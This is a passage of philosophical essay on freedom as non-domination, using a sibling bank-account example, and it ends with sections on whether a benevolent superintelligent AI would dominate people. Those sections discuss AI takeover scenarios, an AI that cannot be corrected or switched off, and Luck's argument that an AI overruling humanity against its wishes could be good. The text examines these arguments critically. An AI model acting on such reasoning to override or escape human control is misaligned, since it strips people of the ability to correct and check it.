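This seems right, but it doesn't show that Lovett's rules achieve nothing. The bank's rule would take away most of Ana's power to refuse Ben. Whoever writes the bank's rules would have that power instead, and Ben would have to hope they stayed as considerate as his sister.

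### Interference without domination

If control is what matters, people can also suffer interference without domination. A seat-belt law interferes with drivers by attaching a fine to one of their options. A kindly despot who decrees the law dominates them. According to Pettit's *On the People's Terms*, a state does not dominate its citizens if they share control over their lawmakers equally, so it could impose the same law, with the same fine, without dominating drivers.

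People who share control over the law will still dislike some laws, as some drivers will hate any seat-belt law. Under Pettit's tough-luck test, an arrangement passes if those who dislike a law have reason to blame bad luck rather than a will that is hostile or indifferent to their interests. Pettit thinks this requires elections, limits on what officials may do, and contestation, which means challenging a decision through a procedure that can change it. People need information about what the government is doing, and courts, media and streets in which to oppose it.

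Kelly notes that contestation takes the place that many liberals give to consent. Ben's signature on the bank's forms gives him no way to challenge Ana when she refuses a payment. Complaining to her isn't contestation, since she would be judging her own decision. A tribunal that could hear him and order the bank to pay would give him a check on her decisions. It would also make his silence easier to interpret, because he would have somewhere to take a complaint.

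Kelly doubts that freedom from domination requires democracy. John Rawls described a decent society in which officials consult every group and people can contest decisions but lack full democratic rights. That society seems to guard against domination, so a benevolent ruler who submitted to genuine appeals might also avoid dominating people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty: hardly any individual citizen meaningfully controls a modern state. Requiring that each citizen have a fair share of control would make the definition depend on fairness, a moral idea, and Pettit wanted a definition without one.

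With only two people, it is easier to say who controls what. The cases in the table differ in whether Ana interferes with Ben and whether he can check her power to do so.

| | Ben can check Ana's power | Ben cannot check Ana's power |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana interferes** | Ben has asked the bank to let Ana block purchases that would use the heating money, and he can cancel this at a week's notice. She blocks a cello. *Interference without domination.* | The bank follows only Ana's instructions. She refuses to pay for a cello because she thinks Ben should have outgrown music. *Interference and domination.* |
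| **Ana does not interfere** | Ana pays Ben's bills from his account as he asks, and he can end her access whenever he likes. *Neither.* | The bank follows only Ana's instructions, and she pays for whatever Ben asks. *Domination without interference.* |

Berlin's theory distinguishes the rows and Pettit's the columns. The kindly master belongs at the bottom right, as does Ana, given how she has behaved all along. The top-left case shows that Ben can keep control even on a day when he doesn't get what he wants. Pettit assumes that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom only if it is not subject to that person's own will, and Ben can lift this one. The week's notice leaves him stuck for seven days, but without it the arrangement would not restrain him at all.

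### The eyeball test

Control comes in degrees, and nobody can have complete protection against everyone else. Pettit judges how much is enough by what he calls the eyeball test. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear one another's power to interfere, or to defer because of it. They can pass this test and still differ in wealth. Ben has no reason to defer to a neighbour because she owns a yacht, but he would have one if she could have him evicted.

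The test concerns the reasons people have, not how they feel. A timid man passes if the people he trembles before can do nothing to him. A slave fails even if he defiantly stares his master down. Ben also fails if he has reason to think twice before criticizing his sister's new husband, though he enjoys her company and has never felt afraid of her.

Someone who trusts Ana completely could deny that Ben has any reason to watch what he says, because she would pay his rent even if he insulted her. Republicans would have to answer that he has a reason because she could stop paying, however unlikely that is. But the two sides already disagree about whether that possibility matters, so the test won't persuade anyone who thinks a kindly master leaves his slave free. It is more useful to republicans who want to know how strong Ben's safeguards should be. If he could get a refusal to pay overturned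 within a day, he would have little reason to watch what he said at lunch.

### Lukes and Pettit on harm

Unlike Lukes, Pettit doesn't think domination has to work against anyone's interests, so the two can disagree about whether someone is dominated even when they agree on all the facts. If Ana's payments don't harm Ben, she dominates him by Pettit's definition but apparently not by Lukes's.

A case could also count as domination for Lukes but not for Pettit. Suppose Ben's town bans music after six in the evening, by a fair procedure in which he had an equal say. He works all day, so he has to give up the cello, which was the centre of his life. By Pettit's standards the town might not dominate him, because he shares control over its laws. But the town has stopped him from living as his own nature and judgment dictate, which is how Lukes describes domination.

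Lukes's and Pettit's views would be closer if having no master were one of a person's interests. Lovett and Pettit report that republicans usually explain the value of non-domination in terms of a person's well-being. If republicans are right about this, Lukes would also have grounds to call Ana's sole control of the account domination. Pettit can reach that conclusion from the bank's instructions alone, but Lukes would first have to decide whether a contented man is worse off for needing his sister's permission.

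### What is wrong with a kind master

Christopher McCammon addressed this problem in 2015 by describing the kind of power that masters have. He was wary of definitions that count ordinary, harmless dealings as domination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his account, a master's power is *impositional* and *deliberatively isolated*. It is impositional because its holder can make refusing worse for another person than going along, and so can be confident of replacing that person's will with his own. It is deliberatively isolated because nothing checks its holder except his own sense of what is best.

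Ana's power is impositional because Ben could lose his home by defying her. The friend whose encouragement he can ignore has no such power. Ana's power is also isolated, which explains what could be wrong with it even though she is kind. She follows Ben's wishes faithfully, but she is the one who decides that they settle the matter. Similarly, a kindly master might ask for his slave's opinion every evening and follow it every morning, but the opinion would count only because the master chose to count it.

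McCammon's account also helps with the cases that divided Pettit and Lovett. Suppose a society lets masters put slaves in the stocks but not whip them. Each master's power is a little less isolated, though no slave had a say in the rule. But the masters as a group may still be isolated if they consult only one another when writing the rules. Similarly, when the infallible supervisor is involved, Ana no longer decides alone what happens to Ben's money, but she and the supervisor decide it without him.

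Isolation may be only part of the explanation. MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that the people under a kindly master, a decent husband in a patriarchal society or a benevolent despot also share an inferior standing. He discusses Andreas Schmidt's case of a lawless Wild West where everyone shoots so well that whoever fires first will almost certainly kill. Each person has unchecked power over all the others, but nobody ranks above anybody else. Schmidt thinks they dominate one another. MacRae thinks that if we agree, we can no longer say that domination involves subordination, mastery or pressure to ingratiate oneself, and these seem to be much of what is wrong with kind masters.

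Suppose Ben had sole control of Ana's account, just as she has of his. They would be equals, and each would have a reason to treat the other well. If MacRae is right, neither would dominate the other. But each sibling would still need the other's permission to buy a train ticket with their own money.

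## Objections to calling unused, well-meant power domination

Few critics of republicanism would deny that Ana could stop every payment from Ben's account. But some deny that this power can make him unfree if she never uses it against him. Others think the problem with his position is something besides lost freedom.

### Measuring freedom by the odds

Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, holds that other people make us unfree when their actions, or their readiness to act, prevent us from doing something we could otherwise do. Kramer, Ian Carter, Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson would measure Ben's unfreedom by how likely Ana is to interfere. On this view, if she will almost certainly never block a payment, her power to block one barely reduces his freedom.

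To compare this view with the republican one, suppose that two women each have ten choices to make this year, such as whether to move house or change jobs. A kind master has unchecked power over Dora and blocks each of her choices with a probability of 0.01. Eve needs permits from an official, who follows rules that she had an equal say in making and can challenge before a tribunal. The rules are strict, so the official blocks each of her choices with a probability of 0.03. If the choices are independent, the chance that all ten stay open is

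0.99^10 ≈ 0.90 for Dora

0.97^10 ≈ 0.74 for Eve

Judged by the likelihood of interference, Dora is freer than Eve. Republicans consider Eve freer because she shares control over the rules that limit her, whereas Dora can make each choice only because her master allows it.

Kramer and Carter count the combinations of options that a person could exercise together, not just single options. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) explains this with a highwayman who demands your money or your life. You are still free to keep either, but not both. Ten options make 1,023 combinations, counting each single option as one. On average, about 973 of these would be open to Dora and 879 to Eve. Kramer's full measure is more complicated, but Dora also comes out ahead on this simple count.

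The ranking can change if Dora has to stay in her master's favour. Kramer points out that someone who is free to defy a powerful person may not be free both to defy them and to do what the punishment would prevent. Suppose one of Dora's ten options is to criticize her master in public, and he would respond by blocking the other nine. The chance that she can exercise all ten together falls from 0.90 to zero, and the average number of combinations open to her falls to about 489. The official can't punish Eve for criticism, so Eve still has 879 combinations and is now much freer than Dora. Kramer concludes that theories of freedom as non-interference can easily accommodate what republicans have noticed about domination.

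They can accommodate a master who takes offence. But a master who shrugs off criticism leaves all of Dora's combinations in place, and he is the one who matters for benevolent power. According to Goldwater, Carter and Kramer concede that on their view the slave's exposure to interference depends on probability and contingent fact. Boccacci, who also defends the liberal view, admits that domination could even increase someone's freedom in this sense. A woman with no skills to sell might have a generous master who gives her plenty to live on and asks for little. If he freed her, she would be destitute, and other people would interfere with her constantly. Boccacci answers that the master reduces the value of her freedom even if he doesn't reduce its quantity.

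As with Carl and his spiteful brother, republicans ask how likely interference would be if the powerful person wanted it. Dora's master could then close all ten of her choices. If Eve's official came to hate her, the chance that all ten of her choices stayed open would still be 0.74, provided the tribunal did its job.

Treating Dora's choices as independent also hides what is special about depending on one person. Her master's refusals all come from a single will, while Eve's ten applications may fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that he turns against Dora this year and blocks all ten of her choices. Each choice still has a 0.99 chance of staying open, and the chance that all ten stay open rises from 0.90 to 0.99. But Dora also has a 0.01 chance of losing all ten at once, which is practically impossible for Eve.

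The odds still matter. If Dora badly needs all ten choices this year, she might sensibly prefer her master to Eve's official. She would get better odds but have no control over them, and a single figure for her freedom doesn't show that trade-off. The probability view therefore gives us some reason to doubt that Dora is less free than Eve, but none to doubt that her master has unchecked power over her.

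Some critics think the republican answer counts too much power as domination. Gerald Gaus imagined that a former Soviet general in Ukraine had kept a battery of nuclear missiles working through the 1990s as a hobby. The general never fired one, and Gaus knew nothing about him. Gaus found it counterintuitive that his own freedom would have increased when the general gave the missiles up. Boccacci retells Kramer's story of a giant who could subjugate a whole village but loathes the idea and goes to live in distant hills.

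Lovett and McCammon can deny that the general dominates anyone because they confine domination to social relationships in which people take account of one another. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this answer, since people would have reason to take account of the general as soon as they learned about him. The article accepts that he makes them unfree and treats his case as a test of their institutions, since a society with adequate protections would not let a hobbyist keep nuclear missiles.

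That is a sensible response to missiles, which a government can confiscate, but it helps less with giants. In both cases, it is also hard to tell whether removing the danger makes people freer or only safer. Ana's power isn't remote in this way, because Ben depends on it whenever he wants to buy a train ticket. Republicans could give up their claims about the general and the giant without changing what they say about Ben.

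### People who could gang up

Republicans hold that a powerful person's goodness can't make others free, because the checks on her power have to come from outside her. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if they were right, nobody could ever be free.

Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave on her own, but any two could do it together. If one is eager to attack and the other two are kind, the slave is at the mercy of each of the kind masters, since either could change her mind and join the attack. Simpson then supposes that all three are kind, so that the slave would come to harm only if two of them changed their minds. He concludes that the three still dominate the slave jointly, because the slave has reason to stay in their favor and only their own good will restrains them.

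Anyone who lives among other people, even a king or president, is in a similar position, because a crowd could overpower them. Simpson describes a young Dalit, a member of a group that higher castes have treated as untouchable, who draws water from a well that those castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Even if every villager sincerely came to reject caste, only their convictions would protect him from a mob. Republicans don't accept a master's convictions as protection, so it seems they can't accept the villagers' either.

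Republicans could reply that people have no joint power until they combine. But Pettit relies on citizens to keep their government in check, if necessary by revolution, which nobody can carry out alone. Simpson takes from Pettit the example of holidaymakers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. They are able to save him even before they link arms. Simpson argues that if citizens have joint powers of this kind, together they dominate every individual among them, and if they don't, the state dominates them all.

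Lovett and Pettit agree that self-restraint is not enough, but they deny that people who might join forces already have the ability to act together. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two neighbours together would be strong enough to overpower her. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it unless each knew that the other was willing and both knew of a workable plan, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society, it is risky even to sound out a neighbour about attacking someone.

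Lovett and Pettit call people a capable team if, as soon as they wished to interfere, they would know that they shared the wish and how to act on it. Such a team does dominate. In their example, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all know that if one of them tells a black customer to leave, the others will help to force him out. Similarly, if the bank took instructions from any two of Ben's three siblings, they would dominate him together even if they all adored him, because they would have the forms and know how to use them. Three neighbours strong enough to break down his door would not dominate him if they had no such understanding.

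Citizens can therefore be able to act together against a bad government without being able to act together against one another. According to Lovett and Pettit, civic groups and memories of successful protest prepare people to resist a government that breaks the constitution. If somebody called for an attack on a random neighbour, people would be more likely to condemn the call than join in. In 2026, Pettit added Lovett's comparison with drivers. Drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but the rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists together.

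Niko Kolodny objects that the people could turn on someone just by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit replies that people who share a plan for restraining the state don't thereby share a plan to stop, just as drivers who follow the rules don't share a plan to abandon them all at once.

These replies answer the charge that everyone always dominates everyone, but they work less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit concede that a slave with three kind masters may have good reason to fear them even if they have no established ability to act together, because any defiance from him might lead them to develop one. They say he has reason to fear future domination but doesn't yet suffer it. If so, the masters may fail to dominate him only because they have never discussed acting together.

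The village is a harder case. If memories of protest help make citizens a capable team, memories of lynching could do the same for the villagers. Anyone who called for an attack would now meet opposition, but only because the other villagers have changed their minds about caste. Since the protection depends on their convictions, Simpson seems to be right that our freedom depends partly on other people's virtue.

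But this doesn't make Ana's kindness a sufficient safeguard. Although nobody can design a society in which the decency of people in general makes no difference, the bank could end Ben's dependence on his sister's decency by changing one instruction.

### Inferiority instead of unfreedom

Simpson is also sympathetic to the idea that the real problem with a kindly master is unequal status. A slave who knows his master will never interfere has no need to flatter him, but still ranks below him. Kolodny develops this idea in *The Pecking Order* (2023), and Pettit responds to that book in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a colloquium at New York University in September 2026.

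Kolodny holds that everyone has a claim not to rank below another person in a social hierarchy, and suggests that our dislike of ranking below others is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals. One person can rank below another because the other has power over her, has more power over third parties, or receives more regard from people for no good reason. As Pettit presents the theory, the difference must also register with the people concerned, which happens if the stronger party uses the power or welcomes having it, or if the weaker party submits to it. Even then, the relationship may be unobjectionable if something tempers it, such as the inequality being brief or easy to escape, or the two people otherwise dealing with each other as equals.

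By these standards, Ana probably ranks above Ben. If he feels grateful to her for paying the rent, that counts as submission, because Kolodny's examples of submission include gratitude for the kind use of power. The affection between brother and sister may temper the inequality, but Ben can't easily escape it, and it affects most of what he does.

The two theories would differ if Ben had a bank card that always worked and didn't know that Ana could cancel it. Pettit thinks people can be dominated without being aware of it, as long as the person with the power knows about it, so Ana would dominate Ben. But she would apparently not subordinate him, since her power would not have registered with him.

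Pettit objects that Kolodny's ideal makes too weak a case for changing the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife Nora. If inferiority were the problem, Pettit argues, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her, and perhaps regretting his legal power. Nora could also solve it by being defiant, so she would be partly to blame for her position if she were not.

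The argument about Torvald seems hasty. By Pettit's own summary, submission is enough for subordination, and a grateful or anxious Nora submits no matter how much Torvald regrets his position. But suppose that he never uses his power and dislikes having it, and that she feels neither fear nor gratitude. Kolodny's complaint about his power over her would then no longer apply, even though the law would still let him control her life whenever he chose. If that legal permission is a reason to change the law, republicans can appeal to it but Kolodny can't.

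The theories also differ about organizations. Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, so on his view a bank can't be Ben's superior. If the bank itself could refuse Ben's payments at will, Kolodny would have to look for a complaint against the people who make its decisions. Pettit could say that the bank dominates Ben.

Pettit and Kolodny both start from slavery and caste, and Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that lots of things are wrong with these. Lack of freedom and inferiority can both be among them. Siblings who control each other's accounts may lack freedom though neither is inferior, and a clerk whose colleagues look down on his accent may suffer from inferiority though none of them can interfere with him. Kolodny's objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that domination explains everything wrong with a kindly master. It doesn't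 show that the master fails to dominate his slave or lacks power over him. Kolodny agrees that power over people depends on what one can do to them as well as on what one does.

### Domination that children need

Republicans usually hold that domination should be eliminated. Gheaus (2021) argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that eliminating all of it would be bad for children.

On Gheaus's definition, an adult dominates a child by having power that the adult could use against the child's interests with impunity. A loving parent can have such power without ever misusing it. The definition doesn't depend on whether the people under a power control it, because young children lack the authority to control the adults who look after them.

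Gheaus gives several reasons why parents need this power. They make many decisions a day, often with no time to weigh the child's interests against their own. They also share their lives with their children, so parent and child must sometimes take turns getting what they want. A three-year-old can't agree to a compromise as an adult could, so the parent has to decide for both. On a wet Sunday, a father might take his daughter to a railway museum because he loves trains, though swimming would do her more good. Choices like this may not harm her overall, because she benefits from being close to him.

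However, closeness requires more than these small liberties. Gheaus argues that intimacy wouldn't survive if someone constantly monitored how parents used their power, or if parents constantly censored themselves. But parents whom nobody is watching can also do serious harm undetected. Children therefore have an interest in growing up with people who have some dominating power over them, but not in having that power used against them.

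Gheaus concludes that this domination is regrettable but that its benefits outweigh it. Since children can't have intimacy without the danger, societies should keep the danger as small as possible, chiefly by ending parents' monopoly of care. At present, parents can dismiss a nanny their child loves, forbid a friendship or move to another town. Gheaus would give every child lasting relationships with several adults who could not exclude one another except for the child's sake, and suggests compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting. A child who was badly cared for at home could then turn to another adult she knew well.

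John Ferejohn has suggested relying on parents' virtue instead, but Gheaus thinks the evidence on abuse and neglect makes this too optimistic. The godparents are an outside check that leaves room for intimacy. But it is uncertain how much unchecked power intimacy needs. A grandmother who lives with the family sees much of what the parents do, and the parents may still be just as close to their children.

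Someone might object that if parents' power is good for children on balance, we shouldn't call it domination. Lukes left a similar question open about justified paternalism. Gheaus gives us a reason to keep the word. If we decided that the power was innocent because it was justified, we might stop looking for ways to reduce it, and children would lose the godparents. Calling it domination reminds us that it has a drawback even when nobody should abolish it. The objection therefore works better against condemning all domination than against the republican definition.

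Gheaus suggests that love between adults may also require people to expose themselves to some unchecked power, although adults can at least leave. Ben may well be vulnerable to Ana in this way because he loves her. But that doesn't explain why she should have sole control of his bank account. They could be just as close if an accountant read the statements every month, or if Ben had a card of his own.

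## Whether a benevolent superintelligent AI would dominate people

Suppose Ana gets tired of answering Ben's messages and sets up an AI system to do it. The system reads each request, pays the bill and contacts her only if something goes wrong. Ben's rent now depends on the system, but the system might be just a tool through which Ana keeps her power over him. If every AI is a tool in this sense, no AI can dominate anyone, however capable it is, and we should direct any complaint to its owners.

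### Tools and holders of power

Lazar suggests, as a rough test, that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A. A doesn't have to be conscious or morally responsible. The condition about control is meant to exclude tools. If Ana could do only what a court told her to do with Ben's money, we would say the court had power over Ben. Likewise, if a program applies rules somebody else wrote, the power belongs to whoever wrote them. But Lazar thinks a system may hold power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning, and if it works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control it effectively.

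He calls ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to go to the hospital for his chest pain. The answer can affect him substantially, since he may stay at home because of it. The assistant could also have answered differently. This has to mean more than that its output might have varied, since that is true of a slot machine. But an assistant seems to meet a stricter standard too, because it can fit its answer to what he tells it and to the aims its training gave it.

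It is less clear that nobody else controls the assistant. No employee read the answer before the man did, but the company trained the model, wrote its instructions and can withdraw it at any time. Lazar himself observes that when developers make a model refuse certain requests, they are using it to govern its users. So the company controls the general policy, even though nobody controls the particular reply. The company therefore seems to have power over users through the assistant, while any power the assistant itself has seems small and lasts only as long as the company allows.

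A superintelligent AI would meet all of Lazar's conditions if it ran the electricity grid, the hospitals and most trade, chose its own methods, and nobody could correct it or switch it off. A company might still own it on paper but would have no control over it, so the power would be the AI's own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans hold that only agents, including groups, can dominate, so for them the AI would also have to be an agent. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of its surroundings. His examples are a local council that works out how to deal with each new danger to the public, and a team of lifeguards with a ready plan for each of a few emergencies. He is writing about people, but an AI could fit the definition. A dominating agent must also know about its power,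 and a superintelligent AI running the grid would almost certainly know that it was doing so.

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) takes the opposite view, arguing that automated systems cannot dominate anyone because they have no will or intentions, and that governments could make people freer by automating decisions that officials now make at their discretion. For example, a citizen may feel some pressure to be polite to a police officer, who has to judge what counts as reasonable suspicion, but has no need to be polite to a red-light camera. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's loan algorithm may transmit the will of the bankers. They think a public system could avoid this if the people's representatives adopted it, if it considered only factors that everyone could accept, and if citizens could appeal against its decisions.

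This is a good argument for some red-light cameras, but only because the cameras leave so little to anyone's discretion. An AI that worked out for itself how best to help people would have far more discretion than any police officer. If discretion is what makes officials dangerous, Sparks and Jayaram's argument is also a reason to worry about such an AI.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, finds domination in the advertising and social media algorithms that people already use, and attributes it to both the algorithms and the companies behind them. He argues that users lack what Pettit calls "antipower", a reciprocal power over whoever governs their lives. He compares a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise, to a slave who flatters his master. The comparison is strained, since the private window presumably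 solves the problem. In a better example, OpenAI cut off a man who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton grants that the decision may have been reasonable, but it still meant that a company had settled a question about who could stand for office.

Hamilton also answers the objection that dissatisfied users can leave. Leaving is very hard when work depends on these services, and those who leave still live under politicians and laws that the remaining users helped to choose. Maas similarly argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems. Both points would apply even more strongly to a superintelligent AI, because someone who refused to use it would still live in a society that it ran. But Hamilton's remedies, such as making recommendations easier to override and building international institutions to hold companies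 to account, depend on people still being able to impose them.

### Sparrow on the pets of kind owners

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever got control, we would survive at their sufferance, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this hope to make AI "friendly", so that it reliably cares about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that they could succeed completely and we would still be unfree. His argument has roughly these steps:

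1. People are free only if no one has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligent AI would be able to interfere in people's choices, and they would be unable to stop it.
3. Making the AI friendly would change what it wants to do with this power, but would not remove the power.
4. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligent AI.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might lead to superintelligence should reconsider whether to do the research at all.

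Premise 1 comes from Pettit, and Kramer and Carter would reject it.

Sparrow borrows premise 2 from the people he criticizes. He says he struggles to form an opinion about whether superintelligence is likely. But he points out that writers on friendly AI take it as an article of faith that a superintelligent AI could defeat attempts to limit its power, which is why they think its motives matter so much. Intelligence alone might not be enough. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales takes up Sparrow's argument and finds a strong case for this kind of domination if AI systems become capable and numerous, gain control of crucial military and economic systems, and use that control to acquire wealth, technology and political power. On Bales's description, people would have handed over some of the power themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) instead treats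 the gap in capability as itself the source of domination.

To defend premise 3, Sparrow starts with pets. A dog may be free to roam the house, but it runs and plays only because its owner allows it. The kindly treated slave is probably a better comparison for human beings, because the republican definition covers only choices that someone is in a position to make. Most dogs couldn't manage alone, whereas adults already run their own affairs. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that he would like us to be the family pet, but he would be giving up an independence that a dog never had.

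Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then carries it out, acting as their executive rather than their legislature. This is how Ana has treated Ben for years. Sparrow replies that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power have to listen to the reasons of the people subject to it, and those people have to be able to restrain it when they are not convinced. Suppose the residents of a valley vote for a railway, and the AI builds it. The next year they vote against a dam, and the AI builds it anyway because it predicts that they will be glad of it. The residents had no more control over the AI in the first year than in the second, since they got the railway because the AI was willing to follow their vote.

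According to Sparrow, citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. A weaker check may seem enough for freedom when it can be enforced. Ben would be well protected if a tribunal could hear his complaints and give orders to the bank, but only because the bank has to obey the tribunal. If an AI could ignore every court without consequences, a right of appeal would be another thing people had only as long as the AI allowed it.

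Other AI systems might provide the missing check. Bales mentions in a note that systems concerned with human flourishing could build institutions that limit what AI systems can do to people. These institutions might protect people very well. But if people had no say in them, they would be like Ben under the infallible supervisor, who reversed all of Ana's mistakes but took no instructions from Ben.

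### Would not and could not

Sparrow expects that people would try to please even a friendly AI, as cats and dogs try to please their owners, to reduce the chance that it might turn against them. They would not need to please it if they knew it would never turn against them, so he considers an AI that starts out wanting to serve humanity's interests and never wants to change its motivations. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks we would still be unfree because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were *unable* to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

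An AI guaranteed never to want to harm people is hard to distinguish from one designed so that it couldn't want to, since engineers would presumably provide the guarantee through the design. Sparrow's test doesn't separate them either. If an AI with such a design did somehow come to want to harm us, it would have the means, so by that test it would dominate us too.

Pettit's remark about a deep neurosis suggests that an inner limit can remove a power only if it is an incapacity, rather than a firm habit of deciding well. This applies to an AI as much as to Ana.

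In his 2026 paper, Pettit also distinguishes between cases where it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you if it chooses to and cases where it is only possible *that* some agent will come to have this power. He counts only the first as domination, though the second may be well worth worrying about if it is likely. Suppose an AI can't form the will to harm anyone, but an undetected fault might one day damage the part of its design that prevents this. People are then in danger of coming under a dominating agent, but they don't yet live under one. If a few engineers could remove the safeguard whenever they liked, it would already be possible *for* them to turn the AI on people, so the engineers, rather than the AI, would dominate people.

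Yet an AI that can't harm people may still be able to overrule them. Sparrow describes an AI that never acts against humanity's *wishes* in one passage and one that can't act against humanity's *interests* in another, and these are very different limits. An AI that couldn't act against people's interests would be in the team doctor's position. It might ban motorcycles, or move a town off a flood plain over the objections of everyone who lived there. If uncontrolled power is enough for domination, as in Pettit's later work, the AI would dominate people even though it couldn't harm them. To avoid this, it would have to be unable to override people's decisions, and people would need a procedure for making those decisions.

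A fixed design would also fix the AI's idea of what people's interests are. Sparrow warns that this idea might differ from our own. Suppose the designers had defined a good life mainly by its length. The AI could then do exactly what it was designed to do while taking away much of what people live for, and nobody could correct the definition.

Sparrow doubts that something with built-in limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. If it weren't an agent, it couldn't dominate anyone on the republican view. But Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most people are presumably incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and they are still agents. Luck allows that a being with many more impossible desires might less clearly be an agent. Still, on Pettit's account an agent only has to pursue some goals reliably, which it can do even if other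 goals are ruled out.

Such an AI could also meet Lazar's condition of being able to do otherwise. Suppose two towns each need a hospital and there is money for only one. The AI can't choose out of malice, but it can choose either town, and the people in the other will have to live with a decision they had no part in. Being unable to want harm limits what the AI can do to people, but still leaves it with a good deal of power over them.

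### Luck's reply

Luck uses flying to explain why the best case matters. Most people board planes, although a crash would kill them, because flights usually arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds. So if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligent AI would be bad for us, we may not need to estimate how likely we are to get one.

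To test this, Luck puts God in the place of the AI. If we should want to be free, and therefore should not want anything to dominate us, then we should not want God to exist either. The argument requires only a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, so it doesn't depend on any particular religion. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's description of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne derives God's goodness from the last two properties, since such a being would know which action was best and nothing irrational would stop it from taking that action. The argument applies even if this God never intervenes in the world, as long as it could.

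Luck then looks for a difference that would exempt God from Sparrow's argument. God would interfere only for good reasons, but Sparrow says the same of a benevolent dictator. God might consult us first, but we couldn't overthrow God if we disliked the result. A perfectly good being can't have immoral desires, yet people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Luck finds no relevant difference, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument and wants God to exist has to give up one or the other. Luck makes the same point about a distant civilization that could control us but is so wise and kind that it would do so only when that was right. Luck thinks it would be odd to hope that no such civilization exists.

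The comparison won't trouble republicans who are happy to say they don't want a divine master. Luck notes, though, that in 1997 Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he had described. Another difference between God and the AI is that people can decide whether to build the AI. Someone could welcome a perfectly good ruler and still think it reckless to build a ruler and hope it turned out well. But this objection is about risk, and Sparrow's argument is meant to hold even if the AI is certain to be friendly.

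Luck's main argument against Sparrow uses two imagined futures. In both, people and their friendly AI create technologies that transform humanity and, despite the AI's efforts, make people extremely decadent. To protect their lives of luxury, people decide to attack any alien civilization that has superintelligent AI or is close to having it. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates us in it.

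Luck therefore revises the premise that we should want to be free. We should want to be "optimally free", which means not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. The ideal dominator would leave us as much freedom as it could while remaining able to step in when that was right. It would not interfere every time someone did wrong, because interference has drawbacks. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly. Luck finds support in Gheaus's argument that children benefit from some domination by their parents, though Luck denies that adults are vulnerable in the way children are.

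Luck doesn't deny that a friendly AI would have power over us or that it would dominate us, but argues that this need not be bad overall. Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists on seeing that prospect as a threat. Luck, in turn, is not particularly confident that a superintelligent AI would be the right kind of dominator. They disagree about how heavily the loss of freedom weighs against other considerations.

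The two futures are persuasive, but they support a narrower conclusion than Luck draws. The AI that intervenes does so to protect the aliens, against what human beings want and, Luck accepts, against their interests at the time. So the story gives us a reason to want something that could stop humanity from committing an atrocity against others, but not to want an AI that could overrule people for their own good, as a benevolent master does.

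People might also try to get the same protection without submitting to a master. They could authorize the AI in advance to block attacks on other civilizations but keep the right to cancel that power by a vote, much as Ben might let Ana block purchases that would use up his heating money. In Luck's story this would fail, because the corrupted population would cancel the power and then attack. If people couldn't cancel it, the AI could prevent the attack, but it would also dominate them. Luck has therefore found a real conflict between freedom from domination and preventing a grave wrong. But to prevent this wrong, the AI would need only the power to block interstellar wars, not the power to decide where people live or what they read.

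The idea of optimal freedom also has a problem. Luck cites Pettit for the view that freedom from domination comes in degrees, so people could in principle have most of it. But the ideal dominator could interfere in any choice whenever it judged that interfering was right. If it seldom did, people would have a great deal of the freedom that Berlin and Kramer care about, but still almost none of the freedom that Sparrow and Pettit care about. "As much freedom as possible" is reassuring only if it means freedom from interference, and Sparrow never claimed that a friendly AI would interfere much.

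### Knowing best and being in charge

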